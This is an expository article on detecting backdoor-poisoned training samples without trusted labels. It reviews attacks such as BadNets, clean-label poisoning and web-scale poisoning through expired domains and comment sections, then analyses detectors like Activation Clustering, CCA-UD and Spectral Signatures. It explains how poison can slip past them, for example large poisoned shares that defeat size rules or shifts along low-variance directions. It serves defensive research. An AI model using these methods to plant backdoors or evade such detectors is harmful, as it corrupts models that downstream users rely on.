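# Detecting Backdoor Samples in Training Data Without Trusted Labels: Feature Statistics, Perturbation Tests and Distillation

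## Poisoned training data and the kinds of label a detector may need

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose in advance when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In computer vision, the most studied way to plant a backdoor is to put altered examples in the training data, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A detector tries to find these examples, called backdoor samples or poisoned samples, so that the defender can remove them.

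Backdoor samples are hardest to detect when nobody has checked the data. A developer who trains on millions of scraped images doesn't know which are clean, and often can't be sure the labels are correct. Three families of detectors address this situation. The first uses statistics of the model's internal features. The second alters an input and measures how the output or the features change. The third searches for the smallest region of an image that still produces the same output. All three are described as working "without trusted labels", but that phrase covers several situations, and a detector that works in one may be useless in another.

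### The attack

The standard example comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They took a US traffic-sign dataset of 8,612 images and added copies of stop signs with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom, labelled as speed-limit signs. The model trained on this mixture classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs with the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen output, and "speed limit" is the target class. The model averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, against 90.0% for a model trained on the original data, so a routine test would not have revealed the backdoor. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

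The attacker in that experiment also ran the training, but work on detection usually assumes a weaker attacker. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) repeated the stop-sign attack with an attacker who can change some training samples and their labels, but not the training process or the finished model. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) also let the attacker know the network's architecture and training algorithm. In one of their attacks, they changed a single pixel near the bottom right of plane photographs to grey and relabelled the photographs "bird". They used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Poisoning 250 images was enough for their models to put close to 90% of the test images with a trigger into the target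 class, while accuracy on clean images stayed at the usual 92–93%.

Those 250 images are 5% of one class or 0.5% of the whole dataset. Papers quote either number, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a poisoning rate. If all classes are the same size, the per-class rate is the whole-dataset rate multiplied by the number of classes.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, define the attacker's goal by two conditions. The model's accuracy on clean inputs must stay about the same as it would be without the attack, and adding the trigger to inputs from classes other than the target must make the model predict the target class with a probability above a high threshold. They assume the attacker may control up to half of the dataset and may know which defences exist.

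The defender has the advantage once the dataset has changed hands, because the attacker can do nothing more and the defender can inspect every sample and train any model on the data as often as the budget allows. But the defender doesn't know the trigger, the target class or the number of poisoned samples. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) add in *SCR* that the defender doesn't even know whether an attack took place.

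### Wrong labels and right ones

The stop-sign attack is an example of dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger and also changes the label. A person who sees a stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign can tell that something is wrong without any statistics. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), an inspection of about 300 images turned up about 20 mislabelled poisoned ones.

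Clean-label poisoning removes the clue of a wrong label, because the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. Adding only a trigger to these images barely works. In the 2019 experiments, with the trigger on 25% of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. A model can recognise a correctly labelled bird by its beak and wings, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. The remedy was to perturb the poisoned images slightly so that their natural content became harder to classify, which left the trigger as the easier cue.

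Clean-label attacks still need higher poisoning rates and succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). The tests by Yang and colleagues fit that description. All four of their clean-label attacks worked on CIFAR-10, but one needed the trigger on half of the target class. They dropped three of the four from the experiments on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have more classes, because none of the three reached an attack success rate of 80%.

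When pictures have captions, the caption serves as the label. A dirty-label attacker rewrites the caption to name the target, while a clean-label attacker adds the trigger only to pictures whose captions already name it.

### How poisoned samples get in

Placing such samples is cheap. Many image datasets circulate as lists of web addresses with captions, and the domains on those lists expire. Anyone who buys an expired domain can choose which images it serves to people who later download the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images. Poisoning 0.01% of the training data can be enough to backdoor a model trained on captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least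 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets.

This attacker cannot edit the captions, which are in the published list, but can choose which captioned pictures to replace and what to replace them with. The attack is hard to classify as clean-label or dirty-label poisoning because the caption is unchanged but the new picture may be unrelated to it. Six of the ten datasets have adopted the integrity checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended, which let a downloader detect that a file has changed.

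*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines public comment sections as a route for poisoning text data. Such sections appeared on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most language-model training data. In simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the surviving pages passed the filters that developers use to clean such data. Multiplying these three shares gives a chance of about 0.13% that an attempted injection reaches the final corpus.

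Even a success rate of 0.13% can be enough for the attacker, because the attack needs few documents. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), about 250 were enough for every language model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, placing 250 documents takes roughly 190,000 attempts, which automated commenting could make.

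### Train, score, remove, retrain

Most detectors fit into a procedure that Tran and colleagues laid out in 2018. The defender trains a model on the untrusted data, which lets it learn the backdoor, then uses that model to give every training sample a detection score. The defender removes the samples with the most suspicious scores and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. The first model is used only for scoring, so it can be small and take little compute to train even if the final model is large, because the cleaned dataset can be used to train any architecture.

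Deliberately training a compromised model can help detection because the model has to learn the trigger for the attack to work, and that learning leaves traces. Most detectors look for these traces in the deep features. A classifier consists of a stack of layers that turns an input x into a vector of numbers h(x), and a last layer that turns the vector into class probabilities. The vector h(x) holds the deep features, although some detectors read them from an earlier layer.

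Tran and colleagues also tried their statistics directly on the pixels, but this didn't work because ordinary photographs vary so much that the variation hides a small trigger. The poisoned samples could be distinguished from the clean ones in the deep features. They attribute this to training, which favours features that amplify the trigger because the trigger on its own is strong evidence for the label.

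Qi and colleagues define a detector as a function that measures something about each sample and a rule that uses the measurement to decide whether the sample is poisoned. In the simplest case, the measurement is a single score s, and the rule flags the sample when s exceeds a threshold t. The two parts can need different information. For example, the score may need no labels, while the threshold depends on a good estimate of how many samples carry the trigger. When a paper says a method needs no trusted data, it is therefore worth checking both parts.

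Qi and colleagues criticize the whole procedure because the defender lets the attack happen and hopes that it leaves a trace, which may be faint at low poisoning rates and which some attacks deliberately suppress. Their alternative, Confusion Training, requires a supply of clean samples. It gives these samples random wrong labels and mixes them into the training data, so that the model can no longer fit ordinary images but still fits the ones with a trigger.

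Retraining, the last step, shows whether the removal worked. Yang and colleagues compared their own detector, SCR, with random removal on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Models retrained after SCR's cleaning had a mean attack success rate of 0.54%, compared with 93.56% when the same number of images was removed from each class at random. Their overall accuracy on clean images was 94.61%, only slightly below the 94.97% from training on the unpoisoned dataset. The loss was larger in the target class, where accuracy was 92.95%, compared with 95.26% when only the truly poisoned images were removed. SCR discards samples only from classes that look suspicious, so its false alarms are concentrated in those classes.

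### Four things a defender may lack

**A verified set** is a small collection of samples that the defender knows to be clean. Some early defences needed 10,000 to 60,000 such samples for MNIST, a simple benchmark of handwritten digits. In 2018, Chen and colleagues presented Activation Clustering as the first method to detect backdoor samples without a verified set. Later methods that use one need far fewer samples. Qi and colleagues work with as few as 250 to 2,000 for CIFAR-10, and suggest that defenders could take the photographs themselves. SCR uses 30 per class by default, or 300 images for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for CIFAR-100. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues still lists limited access to trusted clean data as a practical constraint on defences. It is also unclear how a per-class requirement would apply to a collection of captioned web images.

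**Correct class labels** are a separate matter, because a photograph can be free of triggers and still have the wrong label. SCR needs verified samples with correct labels. Confusion Training doesn't need the labels, because the compromised model classifies clean images accurately enough to supply them. If every training label were known to be correct, dirty-label poisoning would be impossible, but clean-label poisoning would be no easier to find. Detectors built for dirty-label attacks have to tolerate wrong labels anyway, since they are looking for mislabelled samples.

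The training data may have no **class labels**. Several detectors sort the samples by class and look for a minority within each class that differs from the rest. CLIP is a method for training on pairs of images and captions, which have no classes to sort by. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that many existing detectors therefore cannot run on such data.

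**The target class and the poisoning rate** are the easiest requirements to overlook because they tend to be part of the decision rule. One version of Activation Clustering splits each class into two clusters and flags a cluster as poisoned if it is smaller than the largest share an attacker could plausibly have poisoned, which someone has to specify. Spectral Signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, takes an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples and removes 1.5 times that many from every class. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 250, it removes 375 images per class, or 3,750 in total. If 250 images are poisoned and the method catches them all, it also removes 3,500 clean images, 7% of the dataset, whereas a defender who knew the target class could filter that class alone and lose 125.

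The table lists what several of the detectors require. SPECTRE refines Spectral Signatures with more robust statistics, and FLARE combines activations from many layers. Cognitive Distillation finds the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output. Local outlier detection measures how isolated a sample's deep features are from those of other samples.

| Detector | Verified set | Correct class labels | Any class labels | Target class or poisoning rate |
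|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | No | No | Yes | Largest plausible poisoned share of a class, for the cluster-size rule |
| Spectral Signatures | No | No | Yes | Upper limit on the number of poisoned samples |
| SPECTRE | No | No | Yes | Had both the target class and the number of poisoned samples in the 2026 tests |
| FLARE | No | No | To train the classifier | No |
| Cognitive Distillation | Not for the score | No | No | Not for the score |
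| Local outlier detection | No | No | No | Not for the score, but the defender must choose how much to remove |
| Confusion Training | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| SCR | Yes | For the verified samples | Yes | No |

Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the exact number of poisoned samples when they compared it with other methods. No real defender has this information, so SPECTRE's results in their tests are better than it could achieve in practice.

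### Counting hits and false alarms

Two rates describe a detector once its threshold is fixed:

- True positive rate = poisoned samples flagged ÷ all poisoned samples
- False positive rate = clean samples flagged ÷ all clean samples

Neither of them measures precision, the share of flagged samples that are actually poisoned. A defender is likely to ask about precision first, and it depends heavily on how rare the poisoned samples are.

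If 100 samples in a dataset of 1,000,000 carry a trigger, a detector that finds all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the clean samples will also flag 9,999 clean ones, so only about 1% of the flagged samples are poisoned. In one of the SCR tests on CIFAR-10, 500 of the 50,000 images carried a patch trigger. The false positive rate was again about 1%, which gave some 505 false alarms against 491 correct detections, so nearly half of the flagged images were poisoned. The share is much higher in the second case because poisoned samples are a hundred times more common there, while the false positive rate is practically the same.

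This problem also arises in intrusion detection. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that when real intrusions are rare, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detection system's performance.

How much these false alarms matter depends on what the defender does next. Deleting 1% of the clean data will probably reduce accuracy only slightly, judging by the retraining results above. But about 100 false alarms for every poisoned sample caught is a serious problem if a person has to inspect the flagged samples, or if the goal is to find out whether an attack happened. A flagged sample is weak evidence of an attack, since Qi and colleagues ran eight detectors on a CIFAR-10 training set with no poison in it and they still flagged between 0.8% and 15% of the images.

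Because both rates change with the threshold, papers often report a summary over all thresholds. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against the true positive rate. Its chance level is the poisoning rate, which is 0.01% in the example of a million samples.

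In the same example, AUROC and AUPRC can differ widely. Suppose that the 9,999 wrongly flagged samples all score higher than the 100 poisoned ones. Each poisoned sample still outranks 99% of the clean samples, so the AUROC is 99%, but the AUPRC is about 0.5%. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) warn in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC plots can mislead on imbalanced data like this.

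AUPRC is not always a better metric than AUROC. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show that it can unduly favor improvements in subgroups where positive cases are more common. In backdoor detection, AUPRC also falls as poisoned samples get rarer, even if the detector separates them just as well, so values from experiments with different poisoning rates are not comparable. AUROC doesn't have this problem. The best guide to how a detector would perform on a particular dataset is its true and false positive rates at a stated threshold, together with the expected number of poisoned samples.

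A high true positive rate can also mislead, because the detector may still miss enough poisoned samples for the attack to work. If an attacker plants 10,000 documents and a detector finds 97.5% of them, 250 remain, which was enough to compromise the language models in the 2025 experiments.

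## Activation Clustering: splitting each class into two groups

Chen and colleagues presented Activation Clustering as the first detector to need no verified set. It is based on the idea that a model can put a poisoned sample and a clean one in the same class for different reasons. A backdoored traffic-sign model recognises a real speed-limit sign by its usual features, but puts a stop sign with a Post-it note in the same class because it has detected a stop sign and a note. If the reasons differ, the activations inside the network should differ too, and the samples in the target class should fall into two groups.

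### From activations to two groups

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training sample through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer as a vector.
3. Sort the vectors by class.
4. Within each class, reduce each vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, a technique that describes data as a mixture of statistically independent signals.
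5. Split each class into two groups with k-means, using k = 2.

Step 4 is necessary because distance becomes less useful for distinguishing near points from far ones as the number of dimensions grows. Reducing the vectors to six or fourteen numbers worked about as well as reducing them to ten. On MNIST, detection improved when Chen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer, whereas FLARE, a later detector, clusters activations from all layers.

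K-means looks for two centres and assigns each vector to the nearer one, minimising the sum of squared distances between vectors and their centres. It always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender needs a test to decide whether either group is poisoned.

In step 3, Chen and colleagues' text sorts the samples by label, but their pseudocode sorts them by the class that the trained network predicts. For most samples this makes no difference, because a backdoored network puts poisoned samples in the target class, which is also their label. It can matter for clean samples with wrong labels. If a few cats are mislabelled as dogs and the network still predicts "cat", sorting by label places them among the dogs, where they may form a small separate group that looks like poison, while sorting by prediction keeps them with the other cats. Sorting by prediction should therefore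 tolerate labelling errors better, although Chen and colleagues report no comparison. Both versions still need class labels to train the classifier.

### Three tests for a poisoned group

**Exclusionary reclassification** removes one group, trains a new model on the remaining data and uses that model to classify the removed samples. Let l be the number of removed samples that the new model assigns to their labelled class, and p the number that it assigns to the most common other class. The defender treats the group as poisoned if l/p is below a threshold, which is 1 by default. A model trained without the doctored stop signs should classify them as stop signs, which makes l small and p large and identifies the source class.

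This test sets no explicit limit on the poisoning rate, but the removed group has to contain nearly all the poison. If enough poisoned samples remain in the training data, the new model learns the backdoor again and assigns the removed samples to the target class. The test also relies on poisoned samples having wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, a poisoned image labeled "bird" does show a bird, so a model without the backdoor would probably classify it as one, and the test would treat the group as clean. The amount of training is another obstacle. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the defender must train two models per class, which means 20 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

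The **relative size** test compares the sizes of the two groups and needs no retraining. K-means tends to split a clean class into groups of similar size, while a class with 10% poison should split about 10/90. The defender assumes a maximum share of poison and flags any group smaller than that, so the test misses poison that makes up a larger share of the class.

**The silhouette score** measures how well two groups fit the data. For each sample, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the other group. The sample's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the class's score is the average over its samples. Compact groups that are far apart score near 1, and overlapping groups score near 0. Chen and colleagues suggest flagging a class that scores above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, then treating its smaller group as poisoned, which assumes that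 the attacker poisoned less than half of the class. They add that the defender would ideally use verified clean data to set the threshold, although the method is meant to work without such data.

### The original experiments

On MNIST, Chen and colleagues inverted a few pixels in the bottom right corner of some digits and labelled each one as the next digit up, so the model learned a backdoor into every class. With 10% of each class poisoned, Activation Clustering correctly classified 99.97% of the samples as poisoned or clean. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, was 99.96%. Clustering the raw pixels gave an F1 score of 15.8%.

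Their stop-sign attack used the LISA traffic-sign dataset. Detection was perfect when 15% or 33% of a class was poisoned. At 10% or less, the model didn't learn the backdoor, so there was nothing to detect. For text, they added the made-up signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and labelled them negative. With 10% of the negative class poisoned, detection was again perfect.

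Activation Clustering could fail on a class with natural subgroups if k-means separated those subgroups instead of separating the poisoned samples from the clean ones. "Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering" tested this by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoning it with 4s, 5s and 6s. It also poisoned the varied class of warning signs with both stop signs and speed-limit signs. Across five such experiments, accuracy was at least 99.9% and the F1 score at least 99.68%. The paper attributes this to training, which requires the network to distinguish the source class from the target class, but not a 7 from an 8 once they share a label.

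The three tests were less consistent. Chen and colleagues tried them on ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. The ratio l/p was at most 0.13 for the poisoned groups and at least 3.54 for the clean ones, so the default threshold of 1 separated them all correctly. Relative size was less reliable because the poisoned warning signs split 29/71 and the clean 4s split almost the same way, 30/70. Silhouette scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. A threshold of 0.12 would have caught eight of the ten poisoned classes without flagging any clean ones, while 0.10 would have flagged three clean classes.

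A person can also check a suspicious group by eye. A mosaic of the flagged images labelled as speed-limit signs showed stop signs with notes on them, and an automatic summary of the flagged reviews listed the made-up signature among the main topics. Once the defender knows the source class, they can relabel the poisoned samples and continue training instead of retraining from scratch. On MNIST, this took 14 passes through the relabelled samples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

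### Natural subgroups and small amounts of poison

The success with merged digits doesn't carry over to harder images. K-means minimises the sum of squared distances from samples to their group's centre, which helps explain why. Splitting n samples into groups of n₁ and n₂, with centres a distance D apart, reduces this sum by (n₁n₂/n)D². Suppose that a share ρ of a class is poisoned and that the clean samples form two equal subgroups a distance d apart. Separating the poison reduces the sum by ρ(1 − ρ)nD², while separating the subgroups reduces it by roughly nd²/4. The poison must lie about 1.7 times as far from the clean samples as the subgroups lie from each other if 10% of the class is poisoned, and about five times as far if 1% is. Otherwise k-means finds the subgroups and leaves the poison mixed in with one of them.

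*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* documents this failure in 18 attacks on CIFAR-10 with barely visible triggers. The poisoned activations separated fairly clearly from the clean ones in a wide network but mostly overlapped with them in a more compact one. In the compact network, the false positive rate approached 50% for many attacks, as expected if k-means had split the clean images in half. The researchers gave Activation Clustering the target class, removed the group it flagged and retrained. The attack success rate stayed above 70% for two of the 18 attacks with the wide network and for seven with the compact one.

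The recommended silhouette thresholds also fail on CIFAR-10. The highest scores on the clean dataset ranged from 0.23 to 0.52 across the four architectures tested, so even a threshold of 0.15 would flag clean data as poisoned. Clean and poisoned classes are unusually easy to tell apart on MNIST. According to *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a clustering method that sets the number of groups automatically finds one group in a clean MNIST class and two in a poisoned one.

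More poison doesn't necessarily make detection easier. *PiDAn* (2022) tested the silhouette rule on 20 classes from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, with a third of the target class poisoned. At a threshold of 0.10, the rule caught about half of the poisoned classes and wrongly flagged almost 40% of the clean ones. At 0.15, it caught at most 3% of the poisoned classes. Clean and poisoned classes both scored roughly 0.08 to 0.14, so the score couldn't reliably separate them. When the defender already knew which class was poisoned, the clustering still found 75% to 80% of the poisoned images, with false positive rates of 7% to 12%.

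The size rule can fail in a different way when poisoned images make up a large share of a class. The code that Chen and colleagues released treats any group smaller than 35% of its class as poisoned, according to *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022). *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested this limit on CIFAR-10. When 1% or 5% of the whole dataset carried the trigger, the method found 91.6% and 96.0% of the poisoned images. When 10% did, it flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of five runs, although the attack success rate was 97.2%. The attack had moved 5,000 images into a class of 5,000, so half of the target class was poisoned. If k-means separated the poison correctly, both groups were too large to flag, but Tamang didn't check how it had divided the class.

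The same whole-dataset rate was not a problem on a set of chest X-rays, where the target class made up a larger share of the dataset, so only 28% of the class was poisoned. Activation Clustering found at least 466 of the 471 poisoned X-rays in every run, with no false alarms. On clean CIFAR-10 data, it flagged nothing in three runs and about 3% of the images in the other two, and Tamang couldn't establish why.

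### CCA-UD: more clusters and a test of what they do

*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2024) replaces both the clustering and the test. Its method, CCA-UD, maps the features of each class to two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. It then runs DBSCAN, which builds clusters out of dense regions and determines the number of clusters from the data. The region around a point counts as dense if at least 20 points, including that point, lie within a set radius. CCA-UD treats points that belong to no cluster as poisoned.

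Natural subgroups can now form clusters of their own, so the defender needs a test that lets them pass. For each cluster in class i, CCA-UD returns to the full set of features and computes

β = mean features of the cluster − mean features of verified samples from class i.

The test adds β to the features of verified samples from all the other classes, sets any negative values to zero and runs the remaining layers of the network. If the share of samples the network assigns to class i reaches a threshold, the test treats the whole cluster as poisoned. A poisoned cluster's β should contain the features of the trigger, which the network has learned to associate with class i, while a clean cluster's β should reflect ordinary variation and change few predictions. The test doesn't depend on the size of the cluster or the correctness of its labels, so it can also work on clean-label attacks and on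 classes that are mostly poison.

The table shows results for a dirty-label attack on MNIST with a 3 × 3 pixel trigger. Guo and colleagues used verified data to set both methods' thresholds, aiming for a 5% false positive rate.

| Share of the target class poisoned | Activation Clustering: AUROC | Activation Clustering: true positive rate | CCA-UD: AUROC | CCA-UD: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
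| 2.5% | 56.3% | 0% | 94.9% | 90.8% |
| 5.0% | 62.8% | 9.9% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| 9.6% | 75.7% | 39.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 13.4% | 95.8% | 79.2% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25.8% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 35.9% | 99.8% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 55.0% | 0.1% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

At a class poisoning rate of 35.9%, Activation Clustering separates poisoned from clean samples almost perfectly but flags none, because the poisoned group exceeds the size limit. At 55%, the smaller group is the clean one, so the method ranks clean samples as more suspicious than poisoned ones. Its weak result at 9.6% is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect detection that Chen and colleagues reported at 10% on the same dataset. The networks and triggers differed, and Guo and colleagues drew their poisoned digits from all nine other classes instead of one, which may have scattered them more widely. Clean-label poison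 was even harder to detect, with an AUROC of 61.0% at a class poisoning rate of 13.4%.

CCA-UD also did well on more varied images. On photographs of 12 people's faces, which vary a good deal within each class, it found 98.8% of the poisoned samples with almost no false alarms in the target class. When three triggers targeted three different people, it found 99.7%, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. On CIFAR-10, it found an average of 99.6% over three kinds of attack, with an average false positive rate of 0.2%. However, the lowest class poisoning rate in the CIFAR-10 tests was 9.6%, or about 530 images. Tran and colleagues' attack used only 250, so these results don't show how well CCA-UD handles small amounts of poison in difficult data.

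The improvement requires a verified set. Guo and colleagues used 100 verified images drawn from across the classes, and calculating β requires their class labels to be correct. That is a small number for a dataset with ten classes, but the method needs verified examples of every class it inspects, so the number needed grows with the number of classes.

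## Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE: finding the direction in which poisoned features stand out

Activation Clustering fails when k-means divides a class along some line other than the one between poisoned and clean samples. Spectral Signatures, the 2018 method of Tran and colleagues, finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and flags the samples furthest out along it, rather than dividing the class. If a trigger shifts the features of the poisoned samples, it adds variance in the direction of the shift, and a large enough shift makes this the direction of greatest variance.

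### The algorithm

After training a network on the untrusted data, the defender scores the samples of each class in three steps:

1. Record the deep features of all n samples in the class and subtract their average. The centred features form a matrix with one row per sample.
2. Find v, the top right singular vector of this matrix. This is the unit vector along which the rows have the largest sum of squared projections, in other words the direction of greatest variance.
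3. Give each sample the score s = ((h(x) − average) · v)², its squared distance from the class average along v.

The defender then removes the highest-scoring samples from each class, 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned ones, and retrains.

Tran and colleagues also tried two simpler statistics on a class with 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images. The lengths of the feature vectors differed somewhat between the two groups but overlapped substantially, and projecting the features onto a random direction didn't separate the groups either.

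The defender must also choose a layer. Tran and colleagues found that many of the later layers worked, and reported results for the layer where the method removed the most poisoned images on average. A real defender doesn't know which images are poisoned, so couldn't choose the layer this way.

### Why the poison adds variance

Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned. The clean features have mean μ_D and covariance Σ_D, a matrix that gives their variance in every direction. The poisoned features have mean μ_W and covariance Σ_W. The means differ by Δ = μ_D − μ_W.

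The average of the whole class lies on the line between the two means. Its distance from the clean mean is ε‖Δ‖, and its distance from the poisoned mean is (1 − ε)‖Δ‖. These offsets add to the covariance of the class:

- The clean samples, a share 1 − ε of the class, contribute (1 − ε)ε²ΔΔᵀ.
- The poisoned samples, a share ε, contribute ε(1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ.

The two contributions sum to ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ, so the covariance of the mixture is

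Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms describe the variation within each group. The third adds variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ and none perpendicular to it.

Tran and colleagues prove how large Δ must be for the method to work. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and ε is below one half, it is sufficient that

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The proof has two steps. First, v captures at least as much variance as the direction of Δ does, so

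ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v · Δ)².

Combined with the condition, this gives (v · Δ)² ≥ ⅔‖Δ‖², so v lies within about 35° of the line through the two means. Second, Chebyshev's inequality limits how many samples can lie far from their own group's mean along v. There is therefore a threshold with fewer than a fraction ε of the clean samples beyond it and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples within it.

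This guarantee is loose. When 5% of a class is poisoned, 5% of the clean samples is nearly as many as all the poisoned ones. To be sure of removing everything beyond the threshold, the defender would have to remove almost twice the number of poisoned samples, but the algorithm removes only 1.5 times that number.

The required distance grows quickly as poison gets rarer. With σ = 1:

| Poisoned share of the class | Sufficient squared distance, 6/ε | Sufficient distance |
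|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 | about 11 |
| 1% | 600 | about 24 |
| 0.1% | 6,000 | about 77 |

At a distance of 11, poison that makes up 5% of the class adds a variance of 5.7 in its own direction, while the ordinary variance is at most 1 in any direction. At the same distance, poison that makes up 0.1% of the class adds only 0.12, which is far too little to stand out from the ordinary variance.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant 6. Their statistics suggest that the condition is conservative. In one experiment, adding planes labelled as birds moved the average features of the bird class by 6.2. If the attack used 500 planes and 5,000 birds, the planes' mean was about 68 from the birds' mean. The largest variance among the clean birds was about 285, so the condition would require a distance of about 137. The largest singular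 value still rose clearly when the planes were added, from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. For cars labelled as cats, the largest rose from 1,017 to 1,884 and the second from 892 to 1,031.

### What happens when half the class is poisoned

The requirement that ε be below one half matters in practice because the score depends on distance from the class average. The clean mean lies ε‖Δ‖ from that average, and the poisoned mean lies (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from it. With 10% poison, the poisoned mean is nine times as far away as the clean mean, but with 50% poison the distances are equal. Both groups then get similar scores, which are squared distances, even if the groups are far from each other.

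This probably explains a result that Tamang left unexplained. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of Spectral Signatures fell from 93.4% when 1% of the dataset was poisoned to 81.1% at 5% and 54.5% at 10%. Poisoned samples made up 9%, 33% and 50% of the target class, respectively.

The middle value understates how well the poisoned images were ranked within the target class. Raw scores aren't comparable between classes, so Tamang replaced each one with its percentile within its class. The top-scoring images in every clean class therefore also get high percentiles, and many outrank poisoned images. Even a perfect ranking within the target class would have given AUROCs of only about 96%, 85% and 78%. The first two measured values are close to these ceilings, but the third is close to chance. On Tamang's chest X-rays, where the poisoned share of the target class never exceeded 28%, all three values were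 within a percentage point of the ceiling.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested 18 attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 250 and with 500 poisoned images. The triggers were single pixels or small shapes. With 500 poisoned images, the method never left more than seven in the data. With 250, it left at most one poisoned image for 13 of the attacks, and 7, 10, 14, 24 and 57 for the other five.

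After retraining, the attack success rate was never more than 1.5 percentage points above the rate for a model trained on clean data. The highest rate was 8.3%, in an attack on the class "cat", but the clean model put 8.0% of those test images in that class. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

The case with 57 images left was an attack on the class "bird" that was weak from the start, with a success rate of 74.2%. Retraining with those 57 images still in the data reduced the rate to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for the clean model, so they were too few to reinstall the backdoor. The five attacks that left more than one image behind were all among the six least successful. This fits the derivation, since a network that has only partly learned a trigger probably produces a weaker signal for it in the features, which makes Δ smaller.

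Leaving about 60 poisoned images in the training set is not always safe. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor on CIFAR-10 using 62 images with a periodic pattern, and it succeeded 74.4% of the time.

Natural subgroups within a class caused little trouble in Tran and colleagues' tests. They merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and added car images with a trigger to it. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight experiments. When they instead added pet images with a trigger to the car class, the method left at most six poisoned images.

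### Poison in a direction with little variance

Hayase and colleagues repeated the single-pixel attack with trucks labelled as deer and got worse results from Spectral Signatures. The method removed 471 of the poisoned images when there were 500, but only 103 when there were 250 and none when there were 125.

They trace these failures to the choice of direction. Deep features vary much more in some directions than in others, and v is the direction in which the clean and poisoned features together vary most. If the poison shifts the features in a direction where clean images hardly differ, the variance it adds can be large for that direction but still small compared with the variance elsewhere, so the defender looks for the poison in the wrong direction.

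For example, suppose that clean features have a standard deviation of 10 along axis A and 0.5 along axis B. The attacker poisons 2% of the class, which shifts those samples by 5 units along B, ten times the clean standard deviation. The variance is 100 along A but only 0.74 along B, of which 0.25 is ordinary variation and 0.02 × 0.98 × 25 = 0.49 comes from the poison. Spectral Signatures chooses A because its variance is larger, but the poisoned samples look like any others along that axis.

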